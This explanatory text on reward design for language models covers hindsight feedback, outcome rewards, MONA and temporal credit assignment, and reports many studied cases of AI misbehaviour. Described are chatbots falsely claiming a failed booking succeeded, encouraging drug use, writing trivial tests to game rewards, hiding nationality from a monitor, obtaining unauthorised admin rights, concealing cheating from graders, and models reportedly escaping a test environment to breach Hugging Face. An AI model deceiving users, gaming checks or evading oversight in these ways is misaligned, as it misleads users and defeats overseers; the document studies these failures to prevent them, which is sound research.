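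Partial hindsight corrects a false belief only if the revealed outcome shows that the belief is false. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The dishwasher had adjustable racks, so the outcome gave the customer no reason to complain, even though they had paid $180 too much.

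The experiment also doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from waiting for an outcome. The chatbot's false claims contradicted product details in its own prompt, so an evaluator with the same details could have spotted them without simulating a purchase. The results therefore show that evaluators need information the chatbot can't distort, and a simulated outcome is one way to supply it. A table of facts wouldn't settle whether someone should change careers, for example, but a world model would also have less information to base its prediction on.

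### What customers thought before and after

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, trained with DPO on shopping conversations, with 200 people and ten scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used the model trained on immediate feedback and ten used the one trained with partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, asked about features or prices, read replies the model had generated beforehand, and decided whether to buy. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, and participants rated their satisfaction again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, and these choices determined the regret rate.

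| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that compared these models by their immediate ratings would have found no meaningful difference. Those ratings correlated with true utility only for the hindsight-trained model. With the other model, a customer's satisfaction did not reliably indicate whether the purchase had been good.

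The participants were not spending their own money, and they saw the outcome only as a message on a screen. They could ask only about the required feature and the price, so the study doesn't show how either model would handle an open conversation. Ten scenarios are a small sample of a model's behaviour, however many people rate them. In a separate check, the 70B model's preferences between chatbots matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios tested, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. This supports using a simulated customer for simple shopping, but not for decisions with complicated consequences.

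The effects of the training extended beyond shopping. Liang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on general benchmarks after training it only on shopping conversations:

| Test | Original model | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on four hallucination tasks (TrustLLM) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Recognising false answers to questions (HaluEval) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Change in answers when the user's preference changes (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
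| Refusing to reveal private information | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The harm from immediate feedback was small on most of these tests, and the gains from hindsight were generally larger. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that training on immediate preferences makes models more indifferent to the truth, but it tested the same trained Llama models, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Training on thumbs-up ratings

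Training on users' own ratings provides independent evidence. Developers find these ratings attractive because they are free to collect and reflect what customers like. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model learned to agree with extreme political views and to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

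In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped making false claims but began to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather. In the therapy setting, mixing in safety training data, up to 75% of the total, also did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

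Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy conversations with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in their background and treated everyone else appropriately. As with inoculation, the reward had tied the behaviour to a feature of the input. The model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity, because these tests lacked the cues.

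Another of their settings shows that waiting for an outcome helps only if the wait is long enough. The user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and a user who tried it enjoyed it at first. The ratings came after this good experience but before the harm, so the experience could raise them for the rest of the conversation, and the model learned to play down the risks.

All of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the smoking set-up was unrealistic. A case with real users followed in spring 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward based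 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch of the GPT‑4o update, users who tried it liked it, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and launched it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI didn't publish a test that isolated the effect of training on thumbs-up ratings. The episode is good evidence that quick approval can hide a fault, but weaker evidence that this training caused it.

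*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined user ratings of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs-up more often than average. The paper presents this as a possible weakness of training on short-term preferences, but also includes the possibility that people simply want to defer to an assistant. That preference might last even after users knew the consequences, in which case later ratings would not correct it.

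### Scoring a reply by the rest of the conversation

A reply also has consequences within the conversation. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, scored each reply by simulating how the conversation would continue:

score of a reply = average of R(whole conversation) over possible continuations.

Here the action is one turn, and the score is an estimate of its action value. R is a measure of success at the user's task plus a judge model's rating of the interaction, minus a penalty for the amount of text. A language model given the user's goal plays the user. Simulating entire conversations for every reply would take a lot of compute, so the method simulates at most a few turns ahead.

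In one example, a user asked for a program to split a text file into words. One reply supplied code, but the code also removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another reply asked what the user needed. A judge rating immediate helpfulness preferred the first reply. Both replies scored zero when the code was tested, because the first reply's code was wrong and the second reply contained none. The question scored much higher when the evaluation included the next two turns, because the user's answer led to a correct program.

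Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask clarifying questions. The best overall variant scored 16.5% on mathematics, compared with 12.5% for the prompted model, and 13% of its programs passed their tests, compared with 11%. These gains are modest and the starting points low, although the relative improvement averages 18.5% when a document-writing task is included. On that task, they also trained a version on the same combination of rewards without looking ahead, and it did worse. This comparison is the best evidence for the method because only the horizon changed.

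In a study with 201 people writing documents, the trained model raised participants' satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. None of them used a version trained on immediate rewards, so the gains may have come from looking ahead, from extra training, or from both. The trained model was also too quick to ask for clarification. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

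### Learning from what users do next

Real users can take the place of simulated ones. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) used the next message in a conversation as a source of credit for each token of the reply before it. They gave the model the original prompt together with the user's next message, and measured how the probability of each token changed:

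advantage of a token = log [probability given the prompt and the next message / probability given the prompt alone].

Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, the model adds an explanation, and the user complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of the first extra word from 0.6 to 0.1, that word gets an advantage of log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8. When the next message is unrelated to the reply, the advantages are close to zero.

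The researchers trained on 14,000 real conversations selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its instruction-following score rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval 2, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding prompts. Training it to imitate the replies in the data cut its AlpacaEval 2 score to 18.9%, so the gains came from the users' reactions, not the replies.

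The user's next message still comes before most of a response's consequences. A customer who believed the false claim about 8K resolution might reply with thanks, which would give the method no evidence of a mistake. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method can't distinguish helpful feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses later behaviour on a larger scale. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company releases new versions of its coding agent, Composer, and turns users' responses into rewards. According to a summary on daily.dev, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether an edit survives is better evidence than a thumbs-up, because the user has had time to find its faults.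 But the agent also learned to avoid bad rewards by issuing broken commands and by asking questions instead of making edits. Clarifying questions can help the user, as in the file-splitting example, but these were unnecessary and put off the edits that would be judged.

### When judging the response is enough

Response-only rewards remain the practical choice for much of training. If a policy generates eight responses to a prompt, a reward model can score all eight immediately. A user normally sees only one, so the other seven have no outcome unless someone simulates it. Even the response that the user sees may get no reaction. In the collection that Kleine Buening and colleagues used, about 6,000 of 20,000 conversations ended after one reply. Simulation can supply the missing outcomes, but it takes hardware and time. Liang and colleagues needed four graphics processors to run their 70B model,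 and more than two days to generate a full set of comparisons.

Many qualities of a response can be judged from its text. A competent reader can tell whether a translation is faithful or whether an answer keeps to the requested format, and later events would mostly add noise to that judgement. Users' quick reactions can work as rewards for the same reason. Cursor trained its autocomplete model, Tab, on whether programmers accepted its short suggestions, which they can check before accepting. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. This doesn't prove that the code was better, because acceptance was close to what the training rewarded.

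A separate evaluator has another advantage over the user. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its response, so it can't tailor a deception to that person. It can still exploit weaknesses that annotators share, and a reward model trained on their judgements may have its own faults, such as giving scores that don't depend on the prompt. Some methods, including MONA, deliberately leave outcomes out of the reward, because a model rewarded for outcomes may achieve them in ways that nobody wanted.

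Developers can use early scores for most responses and collect later ratings for a sample, to check whether the early scores predict them. In the shopping study, this check would have exposed the misleading model, whose average rating fell by more than a point once customers knew what they had bought.

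## What problems come with rewarding downstream outcomes?

A developer who can collect later results might use them as the reward. A customer's new television works or fails regardless of what anyone predicted, so a persuasive false claim can't improve the result. But the result also depends on the user, outside circumstances and chance, and it may come late or never. Rewarding outcomes also reinforces whatever led to success, including methods the developer would have forbidden.

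### How many outcomes does it take?

Suppose one response to a common request leads to success for 50% of users and another for 55%. The action is again the whole response. A developer wants a test that wrongly reports a difference only 5% of the time when there is none (the 5% level), and that detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time (80% power). For success rates p₁ and p₂, each response needs about this many outcomes:

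n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With 0.50 and 0.55, this is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or roughly 1,560 outcomes for each response. A difference of ten percentage points would need about 385, and one point about 39,000. The numbers are large because the choice between the 50% and 55% responses accounts for only 0.25% of the variance in the outcomes.

Immediate judgements need far less data. If raters who read both responses pick the better one 70% of the time, about 47 comparisons are enough to show a preference at the same standards. But if the worse response is more persuasive, 47 comparisons can just as easily establish the wrong preference. Collecting more will only confirm it because the raters share the same error, whereas collecting more data on outcomes does reduce their noise.

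A baseline helps when the input predicts part of the result. Suppose the two responses succeed 80% and 85% of the time for the half of users with easy problems, and 20% and 25% of the time for the half with hard ones. Comparing the responses within each group requires about 1,000 outcomes per response in total, instead of 1,560.

Training can learn which of two responses is better from outcomes on other prompts, because every outcome makes a small, noisy change to the same policy weights. For example, if one response is better because it asks a question before answering, evidence for this habit can accumulate across thousands of unrelated requests. Evidence can't accumulate this way for a fact that matters for only one rare prompt.

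### Late and missing outcomes

If outcomes take a month to arrive and the developer updates the policy every day, the policy will have changed thirty times between writing a response and learning from it. The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each response's contribution to the update by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. This ratio can become extreme for long responses. For a response of 500 tokens, it is about 145 (1.01⁵⁰⁰) if the current policy makes each token 1% more likely, and about 0.007 if it makes each token 1% less likely. A few responses then dominate the update. Developers can cap the ratios, but this biases the result.

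Many outcomes are never reported, and these may differ from the reported ones. Suppose a careful response solves a problem for 60% of users and a hasty one for 50%. With either response, 20% of successful users report back. The careful response invites users to return if the problem persists, so 80% of its unsuccessful users report back, compared with 40% for the hasty response. The careful response therefore succeeds in 27% of reported cases and the hasty one in 33%. Training on these reports would favour the hasty response and teach the model to stop inviting users to return.

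Treating an outcome as neutral when no one reports it creates another problem, because a response that is likely to fail then scores better if it keeps the failure from being recorded. Similarly, Cursor's coding agent learned to avoid bad rewards by issuing broken commands. Following up with a random sample of users is safer if most of them answer, but it costs more.

### Users who act on advice

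Suppose a chatbot gives 200 people with back pain an exercise plan that has no effect. Half of them are fit and have an 80% chance of recovering. The others have a 40% chance. Eighty of the fit people follow the plan, but only 20 of the others do.

| | Fit | Less fit | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the plan | 80 | 20 | 72 out of 100 |
| Ignored the plan | 20 | 80 | 48 out of 100 |

The useless plan seems to raise the recovery rate by 24 percentage points. This apparent effect is due to **confounding**, because fitness affects both who follows the plan and who recovers. A developer who rewards the model only when a user follows its advice and recovers would be rewarding it partly for having fit users.

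The solution is to compare everyone who received the plan with everyone who received a different response, whether or not they acted on it. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. A policy that samples its responses randomises the comparison, because users with the same prompt receive different responses by chance. Old records may lack this randomisation. If human advisers gave the plan mainly to people who sounded energetic, and the records don't show how people sounded, a model trained on those records will overrate the plan.

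Including people who don't act on the advice makes its effect harder to detect. Suppose good advice raises success from 50% to 75% among people who act on it, but only one person in five does. The average success rate then rises from 50% to 55%, and detecting that difference takes 1,560 outcomes per response. If the developer could identify in advance the people who would act on the advice, about 55 outcomes per response would be enough.

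### Results that nobody could have foreseen

If a travel assistant recommends the train and a sudden strike leaves the passenger stranded, the bad result comes from what Pan and Schölkopf call nature's move. The effects of such moves cancel out over enough independent trips, but a strike affects everyone who took the train that day, so their outcomes aren't independent. If shared events create a correlation of just 0.01 between the outcomes of train recommendations, 1,560 outcomes contain about as much information as 94 independent ones.

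The model's input and tools determine what it could have foreseen. If a union announced the strike the day before and the model could search the news, failing to check was a mistake, and the penalty usefully discourages it. If nobody knew about the strike, the penalty only adds noise to training. An evaluator who knows about the strike may not separate these cases and may mark down advice that was sound at the time. Simulating many possible days for each recommendation avoids this, because the strike then affects the score only in proportion to its probability.

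### Routes that an overseer would reject

A learner rewarded for later results has an incentive to find any sequence of actions that produces them, even one its overseers would reject. More data, random follow-up and careful comparisons reduce all the problems above, but not this one, which grows as the learner improves.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes two forms of reward hacking. A single-step hack earns a high reward through one undesired action, while a multi-step hack requires at least two actions together. Multi-step hacks can be harder to notice, because an early action may look harmless while it undermines the evaluation of a later one.

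Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), changes what each action gets credit for. An action is now one step of a task, such as writing a set of tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest immediate reward plus expected future rewards. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + approval.

In MONA, the overseer's approval of an action is an estimate of how much it will help later, made without seeing what actually follows. MONA deliberately gives an action no credit for later rewards, which most methods try to pass back to earlier actions. The learner can still learn long plans, but only from steps the overseer considers useful.

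Approval is a kind of reward shaping, but it doesn't cancel out over a trajectory as a potential does, because MONA never sums rewards across steps. How good the policy is therefore depends on how good the approval is. If the overseer knew the true value of every next state under the best policy, MONA would find that policy. If the approval reflects the values an expert would achieve from each state, MONA does at least as well as the expert.

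### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which they expected ordinary training to produce multi-step hacks. They used the same rewards for ordinary training and MONA, and varied only whether later rewards could affect earlier actions.

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. This score had a weight of 0.1, and the main reward was the fraction of tests that the code passed. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both get full marks for correctness, but the code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all the trivial ones. Ignoring small penalties, the thorough tests lead to a total reward of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and the trivial tests to 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so ordinary training favours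 trivial tests. Under MONA, both sets of tests earn 0.1 at the first step, so neither is favoured.

With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but overly simple tests, sometimes all with the same expected output. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better code. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer because it was already too good at these problems for training to show improvement. The effect may therefore be larger or smaller in normal use.

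In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, so the same finances sounded worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's accuracy fell sharply. The MONA model's accuracy didn't change, and was about as high as is possible without using nationality.

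The monitor did not cause the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded open mentions of nationality, but the model still hid it. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

The third environment was a small grid where a simple program had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the attempt when it detected a box going in. The program could score twice by blocking the camera with another box. The second box added 1 to the reward and each extra step subtracted only 0.01, so blocking the camera raised the total. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives rates from the original team's released results for a neural-network version. With ordinary training, the program blocked the camera in 91.5% of attempts and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never blocked the camera and did the task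 as intended in 99.9%.

These environments show that blocking later credit can prevent a hack that the overseer can't detect, but not how often such hacks arise when nobody designs them in. In a fourth environment, the researchers expected agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to collude in auctions. The agents tried various forms of collusion but never settled on one, so the comparison with MONA was inconclusive.

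### What one-step approval gives up

MONA can't teach a strategy whose benefits the overseer doesn't recognise. In AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging it at the time would probably not have approved it. Where the reward is exact, as in Go, losing such moves brings no benefit in return.

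A developer can recover some performance by letting the learner count rewards a few steps ahead. In the grid environment, a longer horizon compensated for an overseer with poor foresight, but it also made camera-blocking more likely. Even when the researchers added a lot of noise to the approval, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. Finding that horizon is easy when the developer already knows what the hack is, but harder otherwise.

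Farquhar and colleagues suggested MONA for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. They did not recommend it for early 2025 systems, because the risks were limited and developers could still detect and patch most hacks.

### How approval can fail

Showing the overseer what happens next, to improve its foresight, can bring back hidden signals. This happened in the loan environment when the researchers based approval on the result of a final decision by a fixed copy of the model, because the summary's tone influenced that copy too. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer. A more accurate predictor can be worse for this purpose. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward without telling anyone why.

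This requirement brings back the weakness of immediate judgement. Farquhar and colleagues show that MONA removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards, but not the incentive to influence the current approval. The false claim that a television has 8K resolution would still earn a high score from an overseer who believed it. RLHS, which judges responses by simulated results, corrects such errors but can reward the multi-step hacks that MONA is designed to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues rely on other methods to improve the overseer's judgement of single steps, and argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect if the steps are small enough to evaluate.

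Heath replaced exact approval with learned approval in the camera environment. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, a second estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best run produced no hacking, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. A policy that has barely learned the task has also had little chance to learn the hack, so this result doesn't show that learned approval is safe. The second classifier also needed examples of the hack, which a developer wouldn't have if the hack were unknown.

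### Gaming of outcome rewards in practice

Developers' reports from 2026 describe many cases in which models earned an outcome reward in unintended ways. Programming tasks often come from real projects that people have already fixed, and the reward depends on whether the model's version passes the tests. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that, in both training and evaluations, models found fixes in a project's version history or copied working code from leftover files. The developers removed the leaked solutions and protected the test files.

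Blocking one form of reward hacking can lead a model to find another. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes many new ways of reward hacking that appeared in the later stages of reinforcement learning. Agents whose local copies no longer contained the fixes tried to download them from GitHub, which hosts the projects. The team then blocked commands that combined a link to a project with a network tool. It concluded from a manual inspection that the hacking had effectively stopped, but such an inspection can only rule out hacks that the inspectors recognise.

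The most serious case is less clearly linked to training. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during cybersecurity evaluations and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced it. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to the model's behaviour in the evaluation.

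OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives examples from training. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It exploited a weakness in the set-up to copy the original and received a positive reward. Another had to set the time on a social media post, but its interface didn't allow this. It gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and was also rewarded.

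The second task shows why broken tasks are dangerous under an outcome reward. If the intended route is impossible, every honest attempt earns 0. When training compares attempts within a group, as GRPO does, a single attempt that succeeds by cheating gets the only positive advantage, so training on the task reinforces only the cheating. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't ensure every training problem has an intended solution, because of infrastructure faults and the scale of its training.

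A controlled experiment supports the claim that this training can spread cheating to other tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in an environment with an exploitable check, then tested them on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Qwen3-8B's reward hacking rate on HumanEval was 3% after supervised fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning.

Studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often, although the cheating has become more sophisticated, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026). This overview comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It also describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research on whether the model o3 would follow its instructions or its grader when the two conflicted. The model increasingly favoured the grader as training went on, which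 is evidence against the view that reward only strengthens separate habits.

Developers can penalise cheating that a monitor detects in a model's written reasoning, but Rogero notes that this can teach models to hide the reasoning and keep cheating. OpenAI now plans wider use of graders that assess how a model did a task as well as whether it succeeded, and that reward it for reporting a broken task or stopping. This adds a form of approval to the outcome reward, and models may try to deceive these graders too. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to hide their cheating from automated graders. Models also tried to alter their records, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs the graders used.

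### Choosing a reward

The four kinds of reward compare as follows:

| | Response-only reward | Simulated outcome | Observed outcome | One-step approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Low | Moderate, and lower with repeated simulations | High unless the task has an exact check | Low to moderate |
| Delay | Seconds with a reward model | Minutes or longer | Seconds for a code test, months for a life decision | Seconds with a model, longer with people |
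| Cost | Low | High, because each response needs its own simulations | Low per result, but many results needed | High if experts judge every step |
| Openness to manipulation | High, because the response shapes the forecast | Lower, but simulator errors are exploitable | Low for independent measurements, high for users' own reports | High, because the step must only look useful |
| Openness to unforeseen strategies | Low for single responses | Moderate, limited to what works in the simulator | High | Low across steps, unchanged within a step |

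Response-only reward and one-step approval are nearly the same for a chatbot that gives one reply at a time. They can differ in longer tasks, where a developer can either add up the scores of all the steps, as ordinary training does, or apply each score only to its own step.

A response-only reward suits qualities that are visible in the text. Simulated outcomes are more useful when the evaluator's forecast is likely to be wrong and a simulator has information that the response can't distort, as in the shopping experiments. Observed outcomes work best when results are quick and plentiful, someone other than the model measures them, and the developer has blocked the obvious shortcuts. One-step approval is worth using in long tasks where a hidden shortcut could do serious damage and the overseer can judge each step, even if it rules out some good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

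## How is a delayed reward carried back step by step?

Most reinforcement learning methods, unlike MONA, are designed to pass a late reward back through the steps in between to the action that earned it. The standard methods differ in how many steps back a single update carries the reward, and most give more credit to actions closer to the reward.

### The key-to-door task

In *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) designed a simple video game that puts a long distraction between an action and its reward. The learner takes 15 actions a second. It starts with five seconds in a pair of small rooms, where it can pick up a key but earns no points. It then has 30 seconds, or 450 actions, to collect apples worth 5 points each. Finally, it faces a locked door, which it can open for 10 points if it has the key. Nothing it does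 during the 30 seconds with the apples affects whether it can open the door.

The apples matter because their number varies. Each of 120 squares has a 0.3 probability of holding an apple, so a learner that collects them all earns 180 points on average, with a standard deviation of 25, while the key adds only 10 points.

Suppose such a learner picks up the key in half of its episodes (an episode is one full trajectory) and always opens the door when it can. If later rewards count in full, the value is 185 just before the learner takes or leaves the key, 190 if it takes the key and 180 if it doesn't. The advantage of taking the key is therefore 190 − 185 = +5, which a credit assignment method has to estimate.

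### Waiting for the final score

The most direct method is to play the episode to the end and use the full return. Researchers call this a **Monte Carlo** method. The critic's estimate moves towards the return by a fraction α, the step size:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α · [G(t) − V(sₜ)]

The policy update can use the same difference, G(t) − V(sₜ), to estimate the advantage, as REINFORCE does with a value baseline. This estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero over many episodes. This holds even with a poor critic, because a baseline doesn't change the expected update.

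Any one estimate can be far off, though. In episodes with the key, the return exceeds the value by 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 25. In nearly four out of ten of these episodes, the apples are so scarce that the return falls below 185, and the update makes picking up the key less likely. Detecting the difference in average return with and without the key would take about 100 episodes of each kind, for a test at the 5% level with 80% power. A better baseline wouldn't help, because the apples appear after the choice and V can include only their average.

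Hung and colleagues derived an approximate rule that, when the apple rewards vary a lot, the signal-to-noise ratio of the learning signal is inversely proportional to their variance, so doubling the variance doubles the number of episodes needed. Their experiments fit the rule. With no discounting and little variation in the apple rewards, even a fairly simple network learned to fetch the key, but its performance got steadily worse as the variation increased.

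### Learning from the next prediction

**Temporal-difference learning**, or TD learning, doesn't wait for the end of the episode. After each move, it compares the critic's prediction with the reward just received plus the critic's next prediction. The difference is the **TD error**:

δ(t) = r(t) + γ·V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α · δ(t)

Using one prediction to correct another is called **bootstrapping**. If the critic is accurate, picking up the key gives a TD error of 0 + 190 − 185 = +5 immediately. The apples no longer add noise, because the critic's predictions average over many earlier episodes.

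The critic first has to learn those predictions, which is slow with one-step updates. Suppose a shortened game has ten moves and no apples, and the learner picks up the key on its first move and earns 10 points on its last. All values start at zero, later rewards count in full, and α is 1. In the first episode, the first nine TD errors are zero because the rewards and values used to calculate them are all zero. Only the value of the tenth input rises to 10. The ninth input's value rises to 10 in the second episode, and each further episode raises the value of the input before it. The first action doesn't get a positive TD error until the tenth episode. With the Monte Carlo method, all ten values would have reached 10 after one episode.

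The delay is longer with a realistic step size. If α is 0.1, the first action's TD error in the tenth episode is 0.00000001 points, and the first value takes about 97 episodes to reach half its final level. Storing the episode and applying the updates in reverse order shortens the delay. With α at 1, the reward then reaches the first input in a single pass.

TD learning also fails if the learner's input doesn't show whether it has the key. In the original game, a signal appears for one second after the learner picks up the key, and after that only the learner's memory can record that it has the key. If the critic predicts 185 with or without the key, the TD error for picking it up is 185 − 185 = 0. More episodes won't help the policy unless the critic improves. The critic's error is a **bias**, which means it doesn't average out. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) consider bias more harmful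 than noise for that reason in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*.

*Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2021) uses a grid version of the game in which the critic's task is easier, because the input always shows whether the learner has the key and the apple phase lasts only 90 moves. A method that succeeds in this version may not solve the original game.

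### Looking several steps ahead

An **n-step return** uses the actual rewards from the next n moves and then the critic's prediction:

G⁽ⁿ⁾(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + … + γⁿ⁻¹·r(t+n−1) + γⁿ·V(sₜ₊ₙ)

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α · [G⁽ⁿ⁾(t) − V(sₜ)]

Using n-step returns gives one-step TD learning when n = 1 and the Monte Carlo method when n reaches the end of the episode. In the ten-move game, three-step returns carry credit back to the first action in the fourth episode instead of the tenth. In the full game, a larger n also adds more noise from the apples to the return.

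With longer steps, errors also pass from one prediction to another fewer times. Suppose every bootstrapped target is 0.1 points too high and γ is 0.99. Over 450 one-step updates, the errors add up to about 10 points, as much as the reward for the door. With 50-step returns, credit passes through only nine predictions, and the errors add up to about 0.25 points. The error does no harm if it is the same for every action, but it can hide the key's value if it differs between having the key and not having it.

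*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested this in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner trains on a fixed record of past behaviour. It compared one-step and n-step versions of DQN, a method that trains a network to predict action values. The one-step version had larger prediction errors and performed poorly on long tasks with every setting the researchers tried. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) cites recent evidence that n-step returns help on long offline tasks.

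However, *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that training only on short segments can make good and bad policies impossible to tell apart, even with unlimited data. In key-to-door, no 100-move segment contains both the key and the door, so a learner judged on the rewards within each segment gains no reward by picking up the key. An n-step return avoids this only if the prediction at the end of the segment depends on whether the learner has the key. The two results are compatible, since shorter horizons can reduce errors in one task and remove essential information in another.

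### Eligibility traces

**Eligibility traces** spread each TD error over many earlier inputs at once, so the developer doesn't have to choose a single n. Every input has a trace z(s), which starts at zero. After each move, the algorithm makes three updates:

z(s) ← γλ · z(s) for every input

z(sₜ) ← z(sₜ) + 1 for the current input

V(s) ← V(s) + α · δ(t) · z(s) for every input

In the method called TD(λ), a parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how quickly the traces fade. If λ is 0, only the current input's value changes, as in one-step TD learning. If λ is 1, the updates over an episode add up to the Monte Carlo update, provided the values stay fixed until the episode ends. For λ in between, the updates are equivalent to using a weighted average of all the n-step returns, in which each return has λ times the weight of the next shorter one.

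In the ten-move game with λ at 0.95, the TD error of 10 at the door reaches the first input with a weight of 0.95⁹, or 0.63. The first value therefore rises by 6.3 points in the first episode. Over longer delays the weight (γλ)ᵏ becomes very small:

| γ | λ | Weight of a TD error 10 moves later | 100 moves later | 450 moves later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 54% | 0.2% | 0.0000000001% |
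| 0.99 | 1 | 90% | 37% | 1.1% |
| 0.998 | 1 | 98% | 82% | 41% |

### Generalised advantage estimation

Schulman and colleagues applied the same weighting to the advantage, which a policy gradient method needs for its update. **Generalised advantage estimation**, or GAE, adds up the TD errors that follow an action:

Â(t) = δ(t) + γλ·δ(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ(t+2) + …

θ ← θ + α · Â(t) · ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

With λ at 0, the estimate is the single TD error δ(t). With λ at 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the discounted return minus V(sₜ).

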